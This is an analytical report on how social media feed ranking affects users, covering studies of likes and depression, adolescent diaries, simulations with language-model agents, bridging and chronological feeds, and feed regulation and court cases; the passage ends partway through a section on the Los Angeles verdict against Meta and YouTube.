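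The formula behind the estimates is a reason to be cautious about that profile. Being in Mexico adds 1.94 minutes to a user's predicted response, while the next largest addition for any country or activity category is 0.65. An otherwise average user in Mexico would have a predicted response of about 2 minutes per engagement, just below the threshold for the top 1%. Users in Mexico made up about 3% of the experiment, so they could account for much of the top 1%, but the paper's comparison of the two groups does not include country.

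Mexican users may really have responded more strongly, but engagement is so unevenly distributed that a few unusual accounts could also have distorted the estimate for Mexico. This subgroup result needs a second experiment, even though software found it rather than a researcher searching through arbitrary subgroups.

Which users are in the top 1% also depends on the response measured. On average, an extra engagement led people to write 0.042 more tweets and like 0.054 more tweets by others, but the people whose writing increased most tended not to be those whose liking increased most.

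### Aiming attention at the most responsive

Mummalaneni and colleagues advise platforms to find the users who respond most and show their posts to more people. They estimate what would happen if a platform gave one extra engagement to each of about 48,700 users, chosen in different ways:

| Users chosen | Total extra minutes |
|---|---|
| Largest predicted increase in time | 114,894 |
| Largest predicted increase in engagement given to others | 40,243 |
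| Most active | 29,605 |
| Least active | 6,102 |

The advantage of the first group is probably overstated, because the researchers chose its members for their high estimates and then used the same estimates to calculate the gain. Some people will be in the group because errors raised their estimates, and a platform that tried this would see smaller gains among them than estimated. The researchers acknowledge that errors carry through in this way.

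They also suggest building responsiveness into the ranking itself:

Score = probability that the viewer engages × (1 + λ × author's response to an engagement)

The company sets λ according to how much it values authors' activity. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a viewer has a 4% chance of engaging with a post whose author's response is 0.12 minutes, the average outside the top 1%. That post scores 0.04 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.0424. The viewer has only a 2% chance of engaging with a second post, whose author's response is 2.36 minutes, but it scores 0.02 × (1 + 0.5 × 2.36) = 0.0436 and ranks higher. The viewer sees a less suitable post because its author is more likely to stay on the app if someone reacts to it.

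Ordinary engagement ranking doesn't do this, because it considers only the viewer's reaction. But any company that judges changes by total time has a reason to concentrate on responsive users, since two extra minutes from one user count as much as two extra seconds from each of sixty users. Twitter was trying something similar at the time of the experiment, by giving more engagement to users with low activity. X's current boost for posts by small accounts could have the same effect, although it selects authors by size rather than by how they respond.

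Attention is also limited. If Twitter multiplied everyone's scores by 16, the order of tweets wouldn't change, so boosting 1% of authors must take attention from the other 99%. Those authors might then post less, a possible loss the researchers mention but don't include in their totals. Engagement passing from user to user also adds little. Each engagement a user receives leads them to give about 0.1 to others. If that rate held at every step, the whole chain would add only about 0.11 engagements for each original one.

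We don't know whether the targeted users would be better off, because the researchers infer enjoyment from activity and nobody in the experiment reported how they felt. Someone who had drifted away from Twitter and came back because of a few likes might be pleased to be back in touch, or might have been better off staying away, but the measure counts both outcomes as a success. The reverse problem occurs in Besbes and colleagues' model of popular and niche tastes, where a company overlooks a minority because they add few clicks.

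### Likes and depressive symptoms

A company would have more reason to hesitate if the people who respond most to likes were also the most vulnerable. Mirea, Chen and colleagues tested this for depression in *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression* (July 2026), using over 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users. They measured whether people posted more on the day after their posts received more likes than usual, and whether this link was stronger in people with depressive symptoms.

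The researchers used three datasets. The first compared 1,045 people who had mentioned a diagnosis of depression on Twitter with 5,001 users picked at random, some of whom presumably also had depression. The second had 601 people recruited through Twitter adverts, who answered one question about how often they had felt depressed in the past four weeks. The third had 1,089 people recruited mainly through a crowdsourcing site, who filled in a standard depression questionnaire. The researchers registered their plan for the third dataset in advance.

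| Dataset | Link between likes and next-day posts | Added link with depression |
|---|---|---|
| 6,046 users, by mention of a diagnosis | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 601 users, by one question | 0.006 (not significant) | 0.026 |
| 1,089 users, by questionnaire | −0.017 | 0.008 |

The figures are in standard deviations, so 0.030 means that a day with likes one standard deviation above normal came before a day with posting 0.03 standard deviations above normal. The last column compares two groups in the first two datasets. In the third, it gives the change for each standard deviation of symptoms.

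All three differences are in the same direction, which is impressive given how differently the researchers recruited people and measured depression. Most laboratory studies find the opposite, that people with depression tend to respond less to rewards. Mirea and colleagues suggest that the small sums of money offered in laboratories may not motivate people much, and that people who get little company offline may value likes more.

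In the third dataset, people generally posted less after a day with more likes, which complicates the claim that likes reinforce posting. For someone with symptoms one standard deviation above average, the link was still slightly negative (−0.017 + 0.008 = −0.009), and it reached zero only at about two standard deviations above average. So for most people in this dataset, a "greater tendency to be reinforced" meant only that likes were followed by a smaller fall in posting. The researchers found that the link was weaker in people who usually got few likes, which might explain the negative result.

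Some versions of the analysis found no clear difference. In the second dataset, the effect was no longer significant when the researchers used all five possible answers to the question instead of splitting people into two groups (p = 0.30). In the third, people who said a doctor had diagnosed them with depression did not differ significantly from the rest. For retweets, the pattern appeared only in the third dataset. Either a real but very small effect or a modest amount of chance could easily produce these mixed results.

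The effect is probably too small to identify individual users with depression. If a platform selected the users who respond most to likes, it might include slightly more people with depression than random selection would, but most of those selected would not have depression, and the platform would miss most users who do.

### Which comes first

Mirea and colleagues measured symptoms only once, so they can't tell whether depression makes people more sensitive to likes or sensitivity to likes makes people depressed. In an accompanying editorial, *Do Likes Reinforce Depression?*, Huys and Orben warn that a third factor could cause both. They think the time lag in the data suggests that the depression came first. But the lag is between one day's likes and the next day's posts, so it doesn't show when the symptoms began. The researchers also collected people's past tweets, so much of the posting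 must have happened before anyone answered a question about depression.

A study that followed people over time points the other way. A 2026 preprint by Davidson, Turner and colleagues, *Social media reward sensitivity and depressive symptoms over time*, examined sensitivity to likes and depressive symptoms. According to Huys and Orben, greater sensitivity predicted a later decline in mental health, while poor mental health did not predict greater sensitivity later. Orben is an author of both the preprint and the editorial. If the result holds up, sensitivity to likes could be a warning sign. The result still wouldn't show that likes cause the decline, because someone going through a lonely period might start to care more about likes before the loneliness leads to depression.

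The editorial also suggests that what looks like depression may be partly addiction, because clinicians associate addiction with losing interest in most things while responding more strongly to one thing. However, Mirea and colleagues did not measure addiction separately, and Huys and Orben note that Gunschera and colleagues did not find the expected signs of it in their TikTok experiments.

### Adolescents' diaries

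Researchers at the University of Amsterdam, led by Patti Valkenburg and Ine Beyens, have studied individual differences more directly. They ask the same teenagers about their social media use and their feelings many times, then estimate the link between the two separately for each teenager. The first of these studies, *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020), collected 2,155 answers over one week. After passive use, such as looking through other people's posts, 46% of the teenagers tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. This resembles the opening example, since an average would hide the 10% who felt worse.

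Later studies did not reproduce those proportions. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025) cite a follow-up in which 28% of adolescents felt worse and 26% felt better. In their own study, 479 Dutch adolescents aged 14 to 18 filled in a diary each evening for 100 days in early 2023. Of these, 64% were less happy on days when they used social media more, 24% were about as happy and 11% were happier.

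The studies differ in ways that might explain this. The 2020 study asked about the moments after passive use, while the 2025 study covered all use over a whole day. Feeds with recommended videos had also become more common in the meantime, and when van der Wal's team looked at each platform separately, they found large differences:

| Platform | Happiness | Closeness to friends |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | −0.09 | −0.09 |
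| YouTube | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Instagram | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Snapchat | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| WhatsApp | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The three platforms with negative results rely heavily on recommendations, while teenagers use the other two mainly to message friends. This pattern doesn't establish that ranking causes harm, because nobody assigned the teenagers to an app or told them how long to use it. A boy who spends a Sunday alone will probably watch more TikTok and feel less close to his friends, and one who is planning a party will probably send more WhatsApp messages. Differences like these could produce much the same table even if the apps had no effect.

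The average links are also small. Judging by how much each person's answers varied, an extra hour and a half of social media in a day went with a drop in happiness of just over one point on a scale from 0 to 100.

Sorting people by such small effects is error-prone. Van der Wal and colleagues classed effects below −0.05 as negative and those above 0.05 as positive. The average participant filled in 92 diaries, which gives one person's correlation a standard error of about 0.10, twice the cut-off. If every teenager had the same true effect of −0.08, simple estimates with this much error would put 61% of them in the negative group, 28% in the middle and 11% in the positive group, which is very close to the published split. The study's statistical model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, which should remove much of the variation caused by error, so some of the differences are probably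 real. But a teenager's placement in the negative group is weak evidence that social media makes them unhappy.

### Whether the same people stay vulnerable

A better check is to measure the same people again. In *Changing or stable?*, Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) surveyed 297 Dutch adolescents up to six times a day for three weeks in late 2019 and again in June 2020. If some teenagers are reliably sensitive to social media, those with the most negative links in the first round should also have the most negative links in the second.

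The link between social media use and well-being in individual teenagers mostly did not stay the same from one measurement to the next. The correlation between teenagers' first and second results was 0.11 for happiness, 0.25 for self-esteem and 0.05 for closeness to friends, compared with 0.73 for their general level of happiness. Only 3% had a negative link with happiness both times, 6% had a positive one both times, and 51% changed category.

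Measurement error accounts for some of this inconsistency. If half the variation in the estimates was noise, the true correlation for happiness would still be low, at about 0.22 instead of 0.11. The Netherlands also had its first Covid lockdown between the two periods, and Pouwels and colleagues asked about time on social media slightly differently the second time. In an ordinary year, people's reactions might be more consistent.

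The argument about averages depends heavily on how long people stay vulnerable. If the same 10% of users lose 0.45 SD every month, the feed harms them and slightly benefits everyone else. If a different 10% are harmed each month, everyone gains in most months and has an occasional bad one, and the effect on each person averages about zero over several years. Even then, a bad month can do lasting damage to someone who is already in trouble. To protect people in that case, a platform would have to notice when someone's reaction changed, rather than identify vulnerable users once and give them a different feed.

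Usage records may not show how effects differ between users. In *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media*, Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues (2025) studied the same 479 teenagers, 17% of whom were clinically depressed. Those with depression posted as often and scrolled for as long as the others, but reported feeling twice as insecure. A company that looked only at posting frequency and scrolling time would have seen no difference between the two groups.

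### People who want to use their phones less

Individual differences in self-control are easier to act on, because people can reveal a problem by accepting help. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), which estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group to cut their use for three weeks, and gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on particular apps.

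Users given a tool to limit their own use cut it by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although nobody paid them to set limits. Under the two-system model, only users with an impulsive side should want such limits, so this result supports the model for at least some people. Paying users to cut back reduced use by close to an hour a day while the payments lasted. Part of that reduction remained after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming.

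The 31%, or 48 minutes a day, is another average that could hide large differences. Everyone might waste 48 minutes, or one person in three might waste nearly two and a half hours while the others waste none. The second possibility would support offering time limits to particular people much more strongly than changing everybody's feed. But voluntary limits miss anyone who doesn't realise they have a problem, and Allcott and his co-authors found that people were partly unaware of theirs.

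### Which of these studies varied ranking

Only the Twitter experiment changed how a platform ranked posts, and it changed where a user's posts appeared in other people's feeds, not what that user saw.

| Study | What varied | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Mummalaneni and colleagues | Ranking of a user's posts in other people's feeds, and so the engagement received | Yes |
| Mirea and colleagues | Likes received from day to day | No |
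| Davidson and colleagues | Sensitivity to likes over time | No |
| Beyens, Pouwels, van der Wal and their colleagues | Use of social media | No |
| Allcott, Gentzkow and Song | Payment for using the phone less, and access to time limits | Yes |

A chronological feed still shows likes and doesn't limit how long people spend on it. So a person who is sensitive to likes might not benefit from the change, and a person made unhappy by social media might be just as unhappy with posts in a different order. The experiments that changed people's own feeds, such as those by Guess, Gauthier and Kalra and their colleagues, were designed to estimate averages or compare fairly large groups.

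To find out how ranking affects one person's wellbeing, researchers would have to switch that person back and forth between feeds many times, in random order. Wang and colleagues switched people only once, so a bad week at work could look like the effect of a feed. If someone's wellbeing varies from week to week by 0.6 SD, it would take about 28 weeks on each feed to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.45 SD, and by then, if Pouwels and colleagues are right, the person's reaction might have changed. A platform could more realistically switch thousands of people a few times each. That wouldn't identify with much confidence who was harmed, but it could show how widely the effects of ranking vary and whether people who did worse on a ranked feed the first time did so again.

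## Arguments and simulations for and against chronological ordering

Critics of ranking dislike that it predicts how each user will react and that the company decides how much each reaction counts. A chronological feed removes both. Supporters also credit it with benefits that come from other features, such as having an end, and a ranked feed could include some of those features too.

### What users gain from newest first

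Someone reading a chronological feed of followed accounts knows they have caught up when they reach a post they saw yesterday. In a comment on *How the chronological feed is making a comeback*, published by the technology newsletter Platformer, one reader says that seeing how much has arrived since their last visit helps them decide how long to spend reading. When the posts run out, they do something else. But a ranked feed could also stop, so this is an argument for feeds that end. Time order helps mainly by making the end easy to recognise.

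A newest-first feed also has no model that can learn what a user finds hard to resist. If someone lingers on videos of street fights, the next day's feed will not contain more of them as a result. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model, this should lower the chance that the next post appeals to the impulsive side. The feed still contains plenty of temptation, however, partly because people follow some accounts on impulse. People who post can also learn from their reply counts that being outrageous gets more replies, and their followers then receive the outrageous posts in the order they were written.

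Chronological order is easy for users to understand. If a friend's post isn't near the top of a chronological feed, either the friend hasn't posted lately or the post is further down. In a ranked feed, the friend may have posted an hour ago, but the post scored badly. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, cite research on users who form their own theories of how the algorithm works and rewatch videos to signal their interest. But understanding a rule doesn't improve its results. A user who knows why nine posts from a shop appear above their sister's photograph still has to scroll past them.

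Users can also control a chronological feed by choosing whom to follow. Each follow or unfollow takes effect immediately, whereas an unfollowed account can return to a ranked feed as a recommendation. But this control is crude. Someone who enjoys a colleague's recipes but dislikes the colleague's politics has to see both or neither, while a ranking system can learn to show only the recipes. Unfollowing a relative can also cause offence.

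One argument for chronological ordering is that it would limit the platform owner's power. X can reorder everyone's feed by changing one weight, and Gauthier and colleagues found that its ranked feed favoured conservative posts. A newest-first rule would remove this power, and outsiders could check compliance from the posts' timestamps. The owner would still decide which posts to remove, which accounts to suggest to new users and where to put adverts. The owner would also lose the power to demote hoaxes during an election, which some critics of ranking want platforms to use more. Much of the owner's lost influence would pass to the accounts that post most often.

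### How frequent posters crowd out friends

Suppose a user follows 30 friends who each post once a day and ten shops that each post ten times a day. That makes 130 posts a day, which we assume are spread evenly over 24 hours. The user opens the app once a day and reads the newest 26, which go back just under five hours.

| | A friend, posting once | A shop, posting ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the feed | 0.8% | 7.7% |
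| Average posts seen per day | 0.2 | 2 |
| Chance that the user sees at least one | 20% | 89% |
| Days per month with nothing seen | 24 | 3 |

Friends make up three-quarters of the accounts but supply less than a quarter of what the user reads. A friend who wants to be noticed can post ten times a day, as the shops do. This raises that friend's chance of being seen from 20% to about 87%, while each other friend's chance drops only from 20% to 19%. That loss is too small to notice, so nothing discourages the next person from doing the same.

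The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a brief for EU policymakers, warns that simple chronological feeds can encourage spam-like behaviour. The main reason to expect spam is that each new post goes to the top of the feed, so an account that reposts the same advert every hour returns to the top every hour. Supporters of chronological ordering can answer that nobody has to follow such an account. This answer works well for a shop, but less well for a group with thousands of members or a friend who posts too often.

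A platform could fix much of the problem, without predicting anything, by showing the latest post from each of the 40 accounts before showing a second post from any of them. The ten shops would then take up at most ten of the 26 posts the user reads. That would leave at least 16 for the 30 friends, so the chance of seeing a post from any given friend would rise from 20% to at least 53%. This feed would not be strictly chronological, but it would keep most of the advantages of a chronological feed.

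### What else users lose without ranking

Platforms abandoned newest-first feeds because they hosted far more posts than people could read, according to *Suggested for You* (2022), a report from ISD, a research group that studies online extremism. Important posts are easy to miss in such a feed. If a user reads the newest 50 of 200 posts, and three of the 200 are from close friends, there is a 42% chance (0.75³) that the user misses all three. A ranker that recognises close friends can put those posts at the top. A separate newest-first list of close friends could also make them easy to find without any predictions, but somebody has to set it up. Ranked feeds can also bury friends' posts under recommendations from strangers.

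A chronological feed is empty for new users who follow nobody, and new authors without followers have no readers. Reposts by friends can help both. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) compared algorithmic recommendations with peer sharing as sources of unfamiliar material in a large field experiment. The algorithm showed people less novel content than their peers shared, but people engaged with more of it. So a chronological feed with reposts may offer a wider range of new content but be worse at finding what a particular user will engage with. A separate page for recommendations would preserve both advantages, at least for people who open it. Chronological order would hardly work on Netflix or Spotify, where people mostly don't follow accounts.

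The evidence that chronological order exposes people to more untrustworthy sources comes mainly from the Facebook election experiment. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) cite an earlier study by Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos in which Twitter's chronological feed contained less low-quality news than its ranked one. The results needn't conflict, because removing a ranking that demotes bad sources should have a different effect from removing one that doesn't. A company could also filter out untrustworthy sources and sort the remaining posts by time.

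The last objection is that people use chronological feeds less because the feeds are worse. Platformer quotes a *Washington Post* account of a 2014 test in which Facebook varied how long a user's feed stayed chronological after they chose the "most recent" setting. The longer it stayed chronological, the less time users spent on the feed, the less they posted and the less often they came back. The internal report concluded that without ranking "Facebook would probably be shrinking."

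Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, asks whether such a decline would be bad for anyone except the company. The 2014 test can't settle this, because everyone in it had asked for chronological order and some may have wanted to use Facebook less. Still, the fall in return visits is better evidence of lost value than the fall in minutes. Platformer also quotes a *Wired* report that people given chronological feeds in the 2020 experiment were much more likely to move to YouTube and TikTok. For those who moved, some of the time saved went to those platforms.

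### A simulated network of language models

Unlike these tests, a simulation by Larooij and Törnberg switched a whole platform to chronological ordering. It had 500 users, each controlled by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Each user's profile took details such as age, income, religion and party from a real respondent to an American election survey, and a language model added an occupation and hobbies. In each of 10,000 steps, the software picked a user at random, and the model decided whether that user would write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

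Each timeline had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from strangers. Among the strangers' posts, the software favoured those with many reposts. The chronological version showed the strangers' posts newest first instead and left the selection from followed accounts unchanged. The simulation therefore did not test the feed that most supporters want, which contains no posts from strangers.

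The table compares the basic version with the chronological one and with a version that favoured strangers' posts containing empathy and reasoning. Larooij and Törnberg measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 if one person has nearly all of them.

| Measure | Basic version | Chronological | Empathy and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
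| Inequality in followers | 0.83 | 0.51 | Slightly higher than basic |
| Inequality in reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 | Slightly higher than basic |
| Most followers of any user | 203 | 56 | 168 |
| Follows within the same political group | 92% | Little changed | 87% |
| Link between extremity and influence | Weak | Stronger | Much weaker |

In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, chronological order spread attention much more evenly because it broke a feedback loop in which popular posts got more exposure and so became more popular. It didn't make users follow more political opponents, and it strengthened the tendency for more partisan users to have more followers and reposts. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in an unfiltered feed.

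A less worrying explanation is that the correlation between partisanship and followers rose because luck mattered less. In the basic version, the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. Much of the rest may have been luck, because posts that happened to get early reposts went on to get many more. Without that effect, the correlation would rise even if partisan users gained no extra followers. Since the most popular user had 56 followers instead of 203, extreme users may even have had a smaller lead in absolute numbers.

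Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems of social media may come from its basic structure more than from its algorithms. But the basic version of their simulation already filled half of each timeline with popular posts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. When they removed this ranking, political separation hardly changed, which supports their conclusion, but inequality fell sharply, which doesn't.

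The simulation was checked against three patterns that researchers have reported on real platforms: political clustering, concentrated attention and greater influence for partisan users. The basic version produced all three, both with the original language model and with two others. This is a fairly weak test, since many different mechanisms could produce the same patterns and the simulation wasn't fitted to data from any platform. The simulation also doesn't allow for users getting bored and leaving.

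Simulations of this kind sometimes get the direction of an effect right. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes 13,835 simulated users who saw real posts from X, with more verified news added for some of them. Those given more news engaged with it more, and the increase per unit of added news was similar to that in a comparable study of people. But predicting whether people will click on news they see is easier than predicting how a network will grow over thousands of steps, where small errors can accumulate.

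### A model fitted to Italian Twitter

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, started instead from real retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets by highly active users from 2018 to 2022. Each month's data covered 75 to 90 prominent accounts and about 7,400 to 9,400 users.

Their model separates what users see from what they do about it. It assumes that someone who retweeted more last month sees more posts this month, and it divides those posts among the prominent accounts:

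share of views for an account ∝ (number of posts)^γ × recommender's preference for the account

The recommender's preference depends on what the user and similar users retweeted last month. The number γ determines how much posting more often increases an account's views. Other things being equal, an account that posts ten times as often gets ten times the views if γ is 1, and about 3.2 times the views if γ is 0.5. The user's chance of retweeting a post they see depends on how much of that account's output they retweeted the month before.

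The fitted γ was below 1, which suggests that Twitter's ranking somewhat reduced the visibility of frequent posters. However, views were not recorded, so the model estimates them from retweets.

For the chronological feed, Pisani and colleagues set γ to 1 and removed the recommender's preference. Each user then sees only accounts they retweeted last month, in proportion to how often those accounts post. They ran the model 10,000 times for each of 55 months and compared the results with the ranked version:

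- Users made 1.5 fewer retweets a month on average. The data imply an average of somewhere between 11 and 52, so the loss is about 3% to 13%. In a third of the runs, retweets went up.
- Each user's retweets spread over more accounts in every run. The gain was equivalent to about one extra account per user.
- The audiences of different groups of accounts overlapped more in every run, so the debate was less segregated. When only a random 10% of users switched, segregation still fell in 86% of runs.

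Attention spread out even though frequent posters gained an advantage, because the ranked version had concentrated each user's views on favourites. Larooij and Törnberg looked at whom users chose to follow, whereas Pisani and colleagues looked at how users divided their retweets among accounts they already retweeted. This difference may explain why the fall in segregation also seems to contradict Larooij and Törnberg.

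The checks against data are much stronger for this model. It described each month's retweets better than a baseline that repeated the previous month's, except in March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown. Across months, its simulated values correlated with the real ones at 0.86 for retweets per user, 0.85 for the spread of attention and 0.61 for segregation. These checks show that the model describes a ranked Twitter reasonably well, but not that it correctly predicts a chronological one, because the data don't include a chronological feed.

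Some of the assumptions favour chronological order. In the model, users see as many posts after the switch to chronological order as before, although people on real chronological feeds spend less time. The model also leaves out the benefit of discovering new accounts through ranking. Users can only retweet accounts they retweeted last month, so any view of a recommended post from a new account counts as wasted. The model therefore probably underestimates the loss of engagement.

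The model also holds the number of posts from each prominent account fixed and treats users as independent of one another within the month, so switching everybody to a chronological feed is much the same as adding up thousands of individual switches. It therefore excludes the posting race, which is the main reason to expect a fully chronological platform to differ from a small experiment.

### Alternatives to chronological order

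The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report by researchers and policy experts, calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones "a false choice". It recommends that platforms rank for long-term value to the user, even if this somewhat reduces short-term engagement. Quality-based ranking favours posts that meet some standard, such as coming from a reliable source or avoiding insults. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides of a divide approve of. The table applies the arguments about chronological order to these and other alternatives.

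| | Newest first | Quality | Bridging | User-set controls | Limits on scrolling or alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural stopping point | If the user can catch up | No | No | If the user sets one | Yes, for scrolling limits |
| Needs to predict reactions | No | Not always | Often | Not always | Yes, ranking is unchanged |
| Easy to understand | Yes | Partly | Partly | Depends on the controls | The limit is, the ranking isn't |
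| Who shapes the order | Frequent posters, and users through follows | Whoever defines quality | Whoever defines the divide | Users who adjust the controls | The platform |
| Can hold back frequent posters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | As before |
| Helps users find new accounts | Only through reposts | Yes | Yes | Yes | As before |

Quality ranking can be simple. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes Sill, a news service that ranks links by how many people in the user's network have shared them. Anyone can understand that rule, and it doesn't rely on predicting how individual users will react. But it treats popularity within the network as quality, and popularity may be a poor guide to whether a story is true. Someone would have to judge whether stories met a stricter standard, and on a large platform that would usually be the owner, whose power chronological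 ordering would reduce.

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, compared several kinds of ranking in an experiment that they published at greater length in 2026. About 500 Americans first voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. A further 1,000 people gave their views on each topic, read three of the arguments, and gave their views again. The researchers chose the arguments in one of five ways:

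- at random
- by total votes, up or down
- by upvotes from people with the reader's own politics, to imitate a personalised engagement feed
- by how evenly upvotes were split between liberals and conservatives, as a form of bridging
- by upvotes from the other side combined with indifference from the reader's own, to show people good arguments they might otherwise miss, which the researchers call intelligence-based ranking

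In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), the personalised engagement feed left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any of the other feeds, although readers rated its posts favourably. The results partly supported the predictions that bridging would increase agreement and that intelligence-based ranking would improve accuracy, but the effects varied a lot by topic and neither method was always best.

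The experiment had no chronological feed. Random order is the nearest substitute, since a post's age has little to do with its argument. On that comparison, chronological order should do less harm to beliefs than personalised engagement ranking. But people read only three posts per topic, and three forecasts are too few to show which feeds generally make people more accurate. The bridging rule was also crude. It ranked arguments only by how balanced their upvotes were, so one with 20 upvotes from each side would rank above one with 100 from liberals and 90 from conservatives.

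Real platforms are a harder test of bridging. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to give 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X either the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD, and there was no effect on wellbeing.

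The individual results give weaker support for bridging by itself. Polarisation did not change significantly when the extension promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, or when it replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would like. The second of these is the closest of the five interventions to the usual definition of bridging. Polarisation fell significantly when the extension promoted constructive posts and also demoted toxic ones (by 0.042 SD), and when it added news from reliable and politically varied outlets (by 0.044 SD). All five estimates were reductions in polarisation, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

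Chronological order had no significant effect on polarisation in the Facebook and Instagram experiment, but the experiment could have missed a small effect. Chronological and redesigned feeds look more alike in how much they expose people to hostile posts. In the Bluesky experiment that Northwestern University describes, both showed people less contentious content than engagement ranking did.

User-set controls avoid the question of who defines quality, but they depend on people using them. Barua and colleagues built a tool for YouTube's short videos that lets people describe what they want to see more or less of, and tested it on 15 people for ten days. One group had to remember to update their preferences. They averaged 0.14 updates each, and some forgot that the tool existed. The other group received prompts while scrolling and averaged 11.5 updates. Videos they wanted made up 49% of their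 feeds, compared with 20% for the first group. The sample is tiny, but the gap suggests that a control needs to appear while people are scrolling. Frequent prompts could become annoying over a longer period.

Time limits and quieter notifications keep whatever users value in ranking, including discovery and posts from close friends. Voluntary limits cut use by about 16% in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, while turning notifications off didn't reduce phone use and sleep reminders increased it. Limits leave the ranking unchanged, so someone who stops after half an hour has still spent that time on posts chosen for engagement. Limits could be combined with any of the other approaches.

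### Option, default or mandate

Many platforms already offer an optional chronological feed, but few people choose it. Twitter's researchers put the share at 1% to 10% of users. Platformer takes this as a sign that people prefer ranking. Some surely do, but people also leave settings alone because they don't know about them or don't make the effort to change them. Barua and colleagues cite studies in which users rarely discover feed controls and even people keen to set them up gradually forget about them. On X, where the ranked and chronological tabs are side by side at the top of the screen, many of Wang and colleagues' participants used both.

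This inertia makes the default very important. Suppose that 5% of users ever change the setting, whichever default they start with. Then 5% of people have a chronological feed if ranking is the default, and 95% do if chronological order is the default, even with the same preferences. In practice, more people would probably switch away from a chronological default, because companies have a reason to encourage switching with prompts and prominent buttons. A company can also let a choice expire, as Facebook did with its "most recent" setting.

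An optional chronological feed mainly helps people who already know they want it. It does little for someone who would benefit but never looks in the settings, and it hardly changes what authors write, since most of their readers still have ranked feeds. Pisani and colleagues' result for 10% of users doesn't show otherwise, because they chose those users at random, whereas people who opt out differ from other users.

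A chronological default, such as the one Australia's government is planning, would reach many more people while letting those who value ranking switch back to it. It would also give authors a much stronger reason to post often. The default would work less well if the people with the least self-control were the quickest to switch back, because it would then mostly change the feeds of people who needed it less.

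Better Feeds recommends that everyone have a choice of feeds, including at least one designed for long-term value. For children, it recommends making that kind of feed the default, with a non-personalised feed as the fallback if the platform doesn't know enough about what benefits them. A non-personalised feed doesn't have to be chronological, since a platform could show everyone the posts that users in general say were worth their time.

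This plan's weak point is that somebody has to measure long-term value, and a company could choose a measure that suits it, much as Meta tested a survey question by how well it predicted return visits. To address this, the Knight-Georgetown Institute would require platforms to publish their measures and exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, with independent auditors checking the results. It says that most platforms don't run such comparisons for longer than a business quarter, and that small platforms may have too few users to run them.

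A compulsory chronological feed would avoid the problem of measuring value, and it would end the company's control over ranking even for users who never change a setting. But it would take ranking away from people who have good reasons to want it, such as someone who follows 800 accounts and has ten minutes a day. Everybody would face the posting race at once, and they could get a ranked feed only by changing platform. Lawmakers could soften these effects by allowing spam filters, limits on posts per author or a separate list for close friends. They would then have to decide how far a feed can depart from time order and still count as chronological, and each exception would give the company back some control over ranking.

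## Court cases, regulators' findings and feed laws

Governments in Europe, the United States and Australia have begun to choose between options, defaults and mandates. A Los Angeles jury has held Meta and YouTube liable for how they designed their apps, and the European Commission has reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta.

These proceedings have produced evidence that researchers rarely get. Lawyers can make a company hand over emails and can question its executives under oath, and regulators can demand internal data. But each side picks the documents that help its case. A civil trial also decides whether a company should compensate a particular person, which is a separate question from how a feature affects most users.

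### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, had harmed a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley. She testified that she became addicted to social media as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury also found that both companies knew, or had reason to know, that their platforms were dangerous for minors, and that they failed to give adequate warning. Kaley had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

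Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. They argued that these features made the apps a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). They focused on features because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The jurors were instructed to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw.

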